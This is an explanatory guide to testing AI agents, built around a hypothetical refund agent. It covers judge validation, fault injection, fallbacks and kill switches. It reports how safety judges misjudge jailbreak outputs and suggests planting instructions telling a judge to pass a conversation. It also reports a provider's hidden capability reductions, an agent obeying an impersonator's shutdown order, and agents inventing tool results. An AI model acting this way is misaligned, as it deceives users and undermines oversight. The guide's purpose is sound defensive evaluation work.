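Correcting a judge's scores against human labels can appear to work even when the judge contributes nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' own ratings of AI output. The correction almost eliminated the average error, but a constant fitted to the same labels, without a judge, did about as well. Teams should therefore check whether the corrected judge gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone.

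### When two versions share one set of labels

Testers can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every version of the agent only if those rates are the same for each version. Reusing them saves money on labels.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, and a person checked the judge's verdicts on 855 cases in each condition. The judge's specificity was 95% without memory (737 of 772) but 83% with it (566 of 678).

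| | Without memory | With memory | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11.0 points |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20.2 points |
| Judge corrected with the no-memory error rates | 9.7% | 32.0% | 22.3 points |

Memory made the agents less safe, but the raw verdicts overstate the effect. Correcting them with labels from only one condition overstates it slightly more.

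In a worse case, the comparison favours the wrong model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge was given each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judge's error rates and the rest to compare the models. The shared correction used only labels of Qwen's output, as a company's might if it had labelled its current model's output and was considering a new model. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results in biology were as follows.

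| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Both corrected with Qwen's labels | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Each corrected with its own labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

(The leads are medians from resampling, so they can differ slightly from the gap between the columns.)

The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, which was enough to rank Gemma, the better model, behind Qwen. Using shared labels to estimate one set of error rates for both models made Qwen's false lead much larger, because the correction then divides the raw difference between them by J, here about 0.38. As long as J is positive, this can't reverse a lead. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have been confident that the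 worse model was better. When each model had its own labels, the interval no longer supported that conclusion, but it ran from −64 to +53 points, which was too wide to be useful.

Part of the judge's apparent error may come from the study's design. Fiedler asked the judge about the reasoning but scored it on the final answer, so marking down a correct answer for weak reasoning counted as an error. The result is still relevant, since many real judges also grade something slightly different from what their users want to know.

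Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with the difference between them, before sharing any labels. In biology the difference was a clear warning. In mathematics it was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points even though the models were practically equal. J can also stay the same while the corrected rate is badly off, if the judge is stricter on one version and so catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity should therefore each be similar across versions.

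The most dependable method in Fiedler's tests was PPI++, which starts from the violation rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose staff find violations in 6% of a random labelled sample, and the judge flags 10% of that sample but 12% of all conversations. The sample probably had slightly fewer violations than average, so the method raises the 6% by some fraction of the two-point gap. The fraction is smaller when the judge is less informative. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ needs a labelled sample from every version being compared, so the retailer's staff have to label conversations from both versions of its agent.

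### Judges on the output of attacks

Judges that do well on ordinary replies can do much worse on replies produced by attacks, which may be garbled, evasive or only partly compliant. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods against four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. People graded 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The paper then tested four published safety judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%. Changing the threshold of one judge, JailJudge, didn't help, because its scores for harmful and harmless replies overlapped almost completely.

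These errors can make an attack look stronger than it is. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it has a more than 99% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 500. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate based on the judge's verdicts and the lowest after the researchers allowed for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before concluding that an attack worked.

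The title overstates the result somewhat. People graded only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This left out plain refusals, which make up most attack output and which nearly any judge gets right, so the near-chance accuracy applies to the difficult cases. The study also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. Its clearest finding is that almost four in five flags were false alarms. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) were harmful, though its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, since the labellers counted a willing but useless answer as harmful and a judge might reasonably count it as harmless.

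Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem. Majority votes reduce independent errors, but judges with similar training can make the same mistakes. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which evaluates a safety patch for open models, used a committee of three judges, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. On some models, whether the patch appeared to improve or reduce safety depended on which judge was used.

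The retailer should therefore measure its judge's error rates separately on conversations from its hired attackers. Some of these conversations should contain text addressed to the judge, such as an instruction to mark the conversation as a pass.

### A two-step test from healthcare

Many published evaluations skip most of these checks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) screened 11,727 papers and examined 49 that used LLM judges on medical tasks. Thirteen used no human validators, and the rest used a median of three. Thirty-six did no bias testing. Three tested for position bias, two for self-preference bias and one for length bias, and none tested whether verdicts stayed the same over time. In 27 of the studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family. If such a judge grades a GPT model's answers, both may lack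 the same medical fact and therefore agree on a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues propose a framework, MedJUDGE, that tests a judge in two steps. The first is to check whether the judge's scores change in response to features that should not affect them.

| Test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Show the same content in different orders | Scores vary by less than 5% |
| Format | Grade the same content on different scales | Converted scores vary by less than 5% |
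| Length | Correlate scores with length on samples of controlled quality | Correlation below 0.2 |

A judge that fails any of these checks should not be used for that task. The second step looks for more dangerous errors in judges that pass. It covers bias between demographic groups, poor calibration to the severity of a mistake, drift over time, favouritism towards the judge's own model family, and criteria that don't carry over from one medical specialty to another. For moderate- and high-risk uses, one untested critical item is enough to block deployment.

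The order makes sense because the first step takes few resources and needs few expert labels. But a judge that gave every answer full marks would pass all three tests in that step, so the step can only rule judges out. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the pass marks are starting points and that nobody has yet validated them on clinical tasks. In a retail version, the second step might check whether the judge is as accurate on Spanish conversations as on English ones, and whether it penalizes a $200 mistake more than a missing greeting.

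### When the labellers are wrong

These tests treat human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes too. In one set of medical conversations that Li and colleagues discuss, a model's agreement with physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and physicians' agreement with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. RAND reports that its best automated grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. One could argue from these results that validating a judge against people only checks one unreliable grader against another.

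The objection is right that a judge can't show better agreement with people than their labels allow, and errors in those labels can also make the corrected rate less accurate than the raw one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are violations. A labeller catches 90 of them and wrongly marks 45 of the 900 acceptable conversations, so 135 conversations carry a violation label. Suppose also that the judge's true sensitivity is 80%, its true specificity is 98%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. It flags about 73 of the 135, so its sensitivity appears to be 54%. The judge's raw rate is 9.8%, close to the true 10%, but the corrected rate is 13.5%, the same as the labeller's. The correction makes the estimate worse even though the labeller wrongly marked only 5% of the acceptable conversations.

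*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a team can undo this damage if it knows the labellers' error rates and if their errors are independent of the judge's. The retailer can estimate those rates by having a senior colleague recheck a sample against bank and delivery records. Independence is harder to justify, because a polite customer with a false story about a broken kettle is likely to fool both the staff member and the judge. Such shared mistakes make the judge look more accurate than it is. Planted violations help because the tester already knows the right answer.

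Labellers may also disagree because the rule is unclear, in which case there is no single true rate for the correction to recover. If strict staff find violations in 9% of conversations and lenient staff in 4%, correcting the judge against each group will give roughly 9% and 4%, and more labels won't reduce the difference. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures judges against each group of labellers separately, which at least shows the difference. For the retailer, the remedy is again to rewrite the rule.

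How closely a judge matches human raters depends on what it is grading. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that simple corrections to judges' scores worked reliably on measures that human raters scored consistently, but not on measures where the raters varied. In its retail tests, both judges' scores had a correlation above 0.9 with human scores. Across all its tests, judges and people differed most on safety measures, so the paper advises keeping human reviewers for those.

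## How are fallbacks tested, and when do they make things worse?

Testers make part of the system fail on purpose and check that the fallback does what the team specified beforehand. They can't wait for a real failure, because a fallback may go unused for months and its faults stay hidden until it is needed. A badly designed fallback can do more damage than the failure that triggered it, such as by paying a refund twice or passing staff more cases than they can handle.

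### Injecting one fault

The retailer's fallback is first to a smaller model and then to staff. To test this, the tester puts the same kind of program used in the guardrail outage test between the agent and either its model or one of its tools.

1. Write down what should happen, including the time limit and the final state of the order record and the payment account.
2. Send the request for a $38 refund several times without a fault, and record the results.
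3. Inject one fault and send the same request.
4. Save the customer's screen, the log, the order record and the payments in the test account.
5. Compare these with the normal runs and with the written expectation.
6. Remove the fault and send the request again.

Injecting two faults at once makes it hard to tell which one caused a bad result, so testers should combine faults only after the system has handled each one alone.

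| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model outage | Refuse connections to the main model | The smaller model answers, or staff take over if it fails too |
| Slow tool | Hold each order lookup for 30 seconds | The customer learns of the delay, and the agent does not guess the price |
| Malformed reply | Delete the price from the order tool's answer | The refund code refuses the payment and staff take over |
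| Lost confirmation | Let the bank pay, but drop its reply | The customer receives exactly one payment |

In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that automates much of this for multi-agent systems. It records a normal run, then repeats the task with a fault at a chosen message, tool call or model call. They ran 30 programming tasks five times in each condition and delayed a single model call or message by one second. In a simple two-agent system, delaying a model call added an average of 1.05 seconds to the total time, and delaying a message added an average of 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents design, write and test software, the same delays added 48 and 59 seconds.

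The medians for ChatDev were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. The delay may not have caused all of the increase, since agents can take different paths through the same task even without a fault. Testers should also compare normal runs with one another to learn how much the results vary by chance.

### What a fallback has to do

A fallback that starts on time can still fail in several other ways.

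| Property | Test on the refund agent | Example of a fault it would find |
|---|---|---|
| It starts | Cut off the main model for every part of the software that calls it | The "try again" button has no fallback |
| It is correct | Run the ordinary test requests on the smaller model | The smaller model misreads the refund policy |
| Guardrails still cover it | Send a guardrail's test trigger while the main model is down | The smaller model's replies skip the output guardrail |
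| It has capacity | Send it a busy afternoon's traffic | It can serve ten customers but not a thousand |
| No action is lost or repeated | Stop the main model just after a payment, then count payments | The smaller model pays again |
| Users and operators can see it | Read the customer's screen and the log | The log names the model requested, not the one that answered |
| Normal service returns | End the fault, then continue old conversations and start new ones | Old conversations stay on the smaller model |

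A fallback can fail to start because of details that are easy to overlook. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers have to request the fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in every call, because no setting turns it on for a whole account. The code for retry buttons, regenerated messages and continuations after a tool call often builds separate requests, which can omit the fallback. If several agents share a session, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to Opus 4.8.

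Whether a conversation should return to its original model depends on what triggered the fallback. There is no reason to stay on the weaker model once an outage ends, but there may be after a safety block, because the blocked text would keep triggering the classifier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says that after a switch, a conversation stays on the less capable model unless the user changes it back. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch and lower the quality of the rest of the conversation.

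A fallback also helps less if it tends to fail when the main model does. Suppose the main model is down 1% of the time and the smaller fallback model 2%. If the outages are independent, both are down 0.02% of the time. If the same provider runs both, and one in ten of the main model's outages also takes down the fallback, both are down 0.1% of the time, five times as often. The tester should therefore include a fault that cuts off the provider entirely.

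### A refund paid twice

The lost confirmation is the most troublesome fault in the table, because an obvious response to it causes the damage.

1. The refund tool asks the bank to pay $38.
2. The bank pays, but its reply gets lost.
3. After ten seconds, the tool reports a timeout to the main model.
4. The model calls the tool again. The tool updates the order record only when the bank confirms a payment, so the record shows no refund and the price check passes.
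5. The bank pays another $38, and this time the confirmation arrives.

The customer now has $76, but the order record shows one refund of $38. The mistake shows up only in the payment account. The customer may not complain, and the judge will probably pass the conversation, since it appears to contain one timeout followed by a successful refund.

A timeout means only that no answer came in time. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* notes that it is not always possible to know whether something failed. Suppose 50 refund confirmations go missing in a month, but the bank has paid 40 of those refunds.

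| Response to a missing confirmation | The 40 refunds already paid | The 10 not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Send the payment again | Paid twice, costing $1,520 at $38 each | Paid once |
| Assume that it worked | Paid once | Never paid |
| Send it again with the same identifier | Paid once | Paid once |

The last row relies on an idempotency key, an identifier the bank stores with each payment so it can recognise a repeat and return the original result. The key works only if the software builds it correctly. If each tool call gets a new key, the retry looks like a new refund. If the key is just the order number, a customer who bought two kettles in one order can't get a refund for the second. The tester needs a case for each mistake. One refund sent twice should produce one payment, and two genuine refunds on one order should produce two. Switching to the smaller model between the payment and the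 retry is also worth testing, because the second model may build the request differently.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how well such protections work by building software that carries out an agent's proposed actions on a test database, and interrupting it at chosen moments. Every version of the software received the same proposals, which were 96 saved model responses to 24 cases. The full version recorded each action before sending it, used identifiers that the database checked for repeats, and, after a crash, queried the database to find out what had happened. Three simpler versions did none of this.

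| Fault | Repeated actions, each simpler version | Repeated actions, full version |
|---|---|---|
| Crash after the action, or the same request delivered again | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Reply lost or delayed | 66 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The 66 reflects the mix of three kinds of action in the trials, so it isn't the chance that any given lost reply will cause a repeat. Adding an alert and updating a ticket were repeated every time. Moving a case from one state to another was never repeated, because the database first checked that the case was still in the old state. A refund would be repeated if the tool simply pays on request, but not if the bank first checks whether it has already refunded that item.

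When Xu removed only the step that checks the database for the outcome, the software still repeated no actions, but it could not determine whether the action had taken place in any of the 100 lost-reply trials on Linux. A retailer in that position would not pay twice, but it would not know what to tell the customer. With the step restored, the software resolved all 100 trials.

The full version of the protection handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On Xu's Linux machine that was still about 42 a second, far more than a retailer's refunds require. A more serious drawback is that the full version did not mark an action as finished until it had saved evidence of it. When Xu made parts of that saving process fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, so a team also has to plan for storage failures such as a full disk.

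Xu's paper is a single-author preprint, and Xu also built the database that acts on the identifiers. A real bank may ignore them or discard them after a day, so the retailer should run the lost-confirmation test against the bank's own test service before relying on them.

### What agents do when their tools break

Some faults reach the model as an error message, and the outcome then depends on how the agent responds. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested this on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o, both now old models, and ran each task twice per condition. In the runs with faults, roughly 15–20% of tool calls failed. A program checked the final state of the records, so an agent's false report of success did not count.

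The benchmark's headline drop in success rate, from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the requests, not from faults. A separate experiment with Gemini tested different faults, with 80 runs for each.

| Fault | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 of 80 | 98.75% |
| Incomplete replies only | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
| A mixture | 77 of 80 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 of 80 | 93.75% |

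Gupta concludes that rate limits, where a service rejects requests after receiving too many, do the most harm. The best and worst results differ by only four runs, so the difference could easily be chance. The explanation is still plausible. Some agents gave up after a rate limit when they should have waited and tried again, and a team can easily check whether its own agent does this.

The good result for timeouts does not extend to payments, because retrying is always safe in the benchmark, where a timeout returns an error without running the tool. The final-state check can also miss repeated actions. In the travel tasks, for example, it looks for a confirmed flight under the right passenger's name, so a second booking on another flight could go unnoticed.

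Faults that don't go away are much more damaging. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To choose realistic faults, they classified 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects. They then ran 25 tasks with two sizes of OpenAI's open gpt-oss model and three agent frameworks. The 1,350 runs covered each combination three times in each of three conditions: without the fault-injection program, with the program passing everything through unchanged, and with the program injecting faults.

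Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. About 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning the tool kept failing until someone repaired it, so retrying was usually useless. People report lasting faults more often than brief ones, so the researchers treat the mix as a stress test. The low scores also reflect both bad responses and impossible tasks. If the order database has a permanent fault, the refund agent should say so and hand over to staff. That response would get a low task-completion score but should pass a fallback test.

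The share of runs that ended without a timeout or crash fell only from about 98% to 93%, so an operator who watched for crashes would have seen little of the damage. Some agents also answered without using their tools, nearly as often without faults (21 of 450 runs) as with them (27). In one run, a model did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. A conversion from memory may well be right, but a refund agent that doesn't look up the price is making it up.

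The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", somewhat overstates this evidence, which comes from two models of one family and doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either. The choice of framework may matter more, though the evidence for this is weak. One framework tended to try another tool after a failure, while the other two more often stopped using tools. A team that changes its agent's framework should therefore repeat its fault tests even if the model stays the same.

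### Incomplete messages and second routes

If the retailer splits its agent in two, one to read orders and one to decide on refunds, the messages between them can also go wrong. For example, a message might be missing the line saying that the customer already had a refund in May. The message still looks normal, so the second agent approves another refund.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected 15,882 faults into messages between agents across 100 web, office and programming tasks, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, about one in five was silent, meaning that it gave no immediate sign and the agents carried on as if nothing had happened.

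| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content changed | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request for work never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrived, or arrived too late | 0% |

A test that only disconnects parts will therefore miss the faults that are hardest to notice. The retailer should also delete single fields from messages and confirm that the receiving agent rejects the incomplete messages.

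The study also compared three ways of connecting the agents. In two of them, the evidence for a decision travelled by a single route, and about 3% of runs with faults succeeded. In the third, a copy also went directly to the agent that made the decision, and 53% succeeded. Changing how the agents were connected rescued 19–27% of failed runs in a matched comparison, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

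The 53% depends heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence after the second copy had branched off, the only place where a copy can help. When faults occurred earlier, the extra route made almost no difference. In a smaller test where the fault reached both routes, none of 18 runs succeeded, with or without added protections. The second route needs to avoid the fault to be useful. If the order database has the wrong price, sending that price twice doesn't help, but checking the customer's receipt might.

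Different faults also needed different repairs. In a test of protections, resending the message and suppressing duplicates fixed 72 of 106 failures. Checking the evidence and refetching it where necessary fixed the other 34, and no failure responded to both. A second route can also hide a fault. In one set of runs with a second route, every task succeeded, but in 97% of the runs an agent had accepted bad evidence. A tester who looked only at the outcome would have reported that the evidence check worked.

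### When everyone needs the fallback at once

Testers usually trigger a fallback for one conversation, but a real outage sends it thousands. Suppose both of the retailer's models are down for two hours. Each hour, 300 conversations arrive and staff can handle 60, so 480 customers are waiting by the end. Once the models are back, staff still receive their normal 15 conversations an hour, which leaves capacity for 45 from the queue, so they need almost eleven hours to clear it.

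In general, if *λ* conversations arrive per hour during an outage of *T* hours, staff can handle *μ* per hour, and *λ*₀ per hour reach them in normal times, the queue takes *T*(*λ* − *μ*)/(*μ* − *λ*₀) hours to clear. Extra staff both shorten the queue and clear it faster. Doubling capacity to 120 conversations an hour cuts the wait from almost eleven hours to about three and a half.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes fall back on asking a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a burst, a backlog built up, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

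SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some cars also blocked one another. Remote staff who handle each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others.

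Waymo says that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The same fallback failed when many cars needed it at once. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. That seems right about the driving, but the software also controlled when cars asked for help. Waymo is now changing the software to give cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark signals with less delay.

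Reducing the number of requests is sensible, but it doesn't show how many the remote staff can handle. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, or how long its cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't calculate how large an outage the service could now withstand. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites Missy Cummings, an academic at George Mason University, who argues that the outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote assistance.

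Retries can overload a system in the same way. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, argues that overload often triggers retries, which add to the load. Retries also multiply when several layers of software retry independently. If the payment software tries three times per call, the main model calls it three times, and the smaller model then does the same, one refund can lead to 18 attempts. A tester can find the real number by making the bank's test service reject every request and counting how many it receives.

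### The wrong fallback for the situation

A fallback can also start on time, with enough capacity, and still do harm because it doesn't suit the situation. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began the usual response, pulling over, which dragged the woman about 20 feet under the car.

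Pulling over is a good response to many minor crashes, since a stationary car in a traffic lane endangers others, but Cruise's taxi should have stayed where it was. Many of Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and stayed in place when they should have moved. Neither action is safe everywhere, so testing only that a car can pull over or stop is not enough. Testers also have to vary the circumstances and give the software wrong or incomplete information about them, because a failure often damages the information that the fallback needs.

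For the retailer, handing over to staff is usually harmless. But if the main model fails while a refund is under way, the staff member may see no sign of it in the conversation and issue a second one by hand. The handover should therefore list any payment that the bank has not yet confirmed. Testers can check this by interrupting the agent at each step of a refund and asking a staff member who doesn't know where it stopped to complete the refund.

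### Fallbacks that users can't see

A fallback to a weaker model can give customers worse answers without their knowing why. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, users saw a notice when a flagged question went to Opus 4.8. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to the 319-page system card, Fable 5 would still answer requests related to developing the most advanced AI models, with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

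AI researchers objected within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had said it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." One argument for secrecy is that a visible block shows people exactly which wording to change, and Anthropic had said the limit was aimed at those most willing to break its terms. But a hidden limit also catches honest users, who can't report a false alarm they don't know about and may build on the weakened answer. It could also have distorted tests of the model, because evaluators would have scored the weaker answers as Fable 5's best work. With the visible fallbacks, they could at least count the diverted tasks.

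By autumn, Anthropic promised on its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that users would see a notice whenever a request switched models and a label naming the model that answered. The promise covers requests about frontier AI development, which switch from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.

That promise covers Anthropic's own apps. A company that builds on Anthropic's programming interface has to turn on the fallback itself and decide what to tell its customers. It can also miss switches in its own records. Bricken and colleagues explain that a reply normally marks where one model takes over from another, but not when a classifier blocks a streamed reply before any text appears, or when a later message in the conversation goes straight to the weaker model. They advise developers to read the usage record, which lists each model that worked on the reply. To test visibility, the retailer should force each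 kind of switch and check that its daily count includes them all.

### Should rarely used fallbacks exist?

Some engineers think the best way to deal with an unreliable fallback is to remove it. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* says that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. It distinguishes a fallback, which gets the result by a different mechanism, from failover, which repeats the same action on another copy of the service. By this definition, switching to the retailer's smaller model is a fallback, while switching to the same model in another data centre would be failover.

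The article's main example is an outage in about 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show delivery times for every product. The supply-chain database couldn't keep up with the requests, so engineers cached recent answers on each web server. As a fallback, a server whose cache failed would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and it locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses around the world, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the delivery times.

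AWS concludes from this that fallbacks are hard to test, because the failures that trigger them are hard to reproduce. Fallbacks also start when the system is already in trouble, and they tend to be worse than the normal method in some way, or engineers would use them all the time. AWS would rather make the normal method more reliable, or return an error and let the caller retry.

Research on software failures supports the concern about code that seldom runs. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 failures in five widely used data systems. It found that 92% of the catastrophic failures resulted from bad handling of errors the software had already detected, and that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed 58% of the catastrophic failures. The 58% figure also weakens the case for removing fallbacks, since it suggests that many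 of the faults are easy to find with simple tests.

The alternative is to use the fallback often enough that it becomes familiar. Netflix popularized a related practice, now known as chaos engineering, by deliberately causing failures in its live service. Where a fallback is essential, AWS recommends exercising it in production as often as possible. For example, a service might run both its main method and its fallback all the time and choose between their answers at random. The two sides therefore agree that an unexercised fallback is dangerous, and differ mainly on how often a fallback is worth keeping.

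The case for keeping a fallback is stronger for AI systems than it was for Amazon's delivery times. Amazon could improve its own database, but a retailer that rents a model can't make the provider more reliable. Without a fallback, the retailer's customers would also get nothing when the model fails, while Amazon's customers would have lost only a minor feature. A closer comparison is the airport in AWS's article, where staff write flight times on whiteboards when the displays fail.

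Running both models on every request works for lookups but not for refunds, since both might pay the customer. The retailer could instead send 5% of its conversations to the smaller model from start to finish. If the main model gets 96% right and the smaller one 90%, this causes about 3 extra mistakes in every 1,000 conversations, which staff could reduce by giving the smaller model only low-value orders. In return, the retailer would find most faults in the smaller model's settings, guardrails and logs within days.

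It would not learn whether the smaller model can carry all the traffic. Amazon's fallback could not, and AWS says that simulating a cache failure would not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when many servers failed together. The retailer therefore also needs an occasional test in which simulated customers send the smaller model a full afternoon's traffic, in a test environment with the same capacity limits as the live one. The handover to staff needs its own drill, with enough simulated customers to make the queue grow.

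## How is a kill switch tested?

Testers treat a stop as a series of steps. Something raises an alarm, a person or program decides to act, and the order then has to reach every process that could still do harm. They check each step separately, then run and time the whole series in a busy copy of the system, because pressing the button on an idle system shows only that the button works.

### The links in the chain

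The duty manager's two switches, one for payments and one for open sessions, depend on the same eight links.

| Link | What has to happen | How to test it | A fault the test could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A jump in refunds alerts the duty manager | Create the jump with simulated customers | The alert goes to someone who has left the company |
| Decision | The manager or a program orders the stop | Give no warning and time the response | The manager waits for a colleague's opinion |
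| Authentication | The switch obeys authorised people only | Try it from several accounts, and with the login service down | The manager cannot log in during an outage |
| Halting | Every copy of the agent stops, and so does every agent it started | Compare the running processes before and after | A second agent that reads receipts carries on |
| Credentials | The bank rejects the agent's keys | Send a payment with each old key | The bank accepts a revoked key for another hour |
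| Queued work | Refunds that are waiting stay unpaid | Schedule a refund for after the stop | The overnight batch pays it |
| Confirmation | The manager learns what has stopped and what has not | Make one process ignore the order | The screen reads "stopped" anyway |
| Restart | Service returns in stages, after the repair | Try to restart with the fault still present | The agent resumes its old queue |

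If each of the first seven links works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole stop works about 70% of the time. At 99% each, it works about 93% of the time. Testing each link separately can also miss faults in the handover between links, such as an alarm that reaches the right person without identifying which agent to stop.

Authentication can be too weak or too strict. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An escalator's stop button doesn't authenticate users, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. The retailer could likewise let any member of staff use its mildest stop, a ten-minute pause on payments. Ending every session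 or turning payments back on would still require the duty manager. Testers should then confirm that junior staff can pause payments but cannot resume them.

The person who presses a kill switch needs confirmation, because people who get no response tend to try something else. In 2013, passengers on a London Underground train at Holland Park station pulled the alarm when smoke filled their carriage. According to Perez, the alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers it had been received, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. A duty manager who presses the switch and sees nothing change might start shutting down servers at random, which could do more damage than the original fault.

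### Immediate and controlled stops

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. They carry over fairly well to software.

| Category | On a machine | On the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Revoke the payment key immediately |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, then the power goes off | Refuse new refunds, finish those under way, then revoke the key |
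| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on | Pause refunds but keep the key and the open sessions |

An immediate stop can itself cause harm. A chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control while it runs, and cutting the power may release them. An emergency stop on an escalator can injure riders, so ordinary stops slow the steps gradually. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

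If the retailer stops the system immediately after the bank pays a refund but before the order record is updated, the customer may be refunded twice, as can happen when a confirmation is lost. A controlled stop avoids this, but it gives a runaway agent extra time and relies on software that may itself be faulty. An agent may also fail to cooperate, which needs separate tests. A sensible compromise is a controlled stop with a deadline. The system gets ten seconds to finish the refunds under way, and then its key is revoked even if some are unfinished. To test this, the tester makes one process hang during those ten seconds and checks that the bank rejects the key in the eleventh second.

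Category 2 suits a suspected false alarm because service can return quickly. It is also the weakest of the three categories, because the agent can make payments again as soon as a person or a bug lifts the pause.

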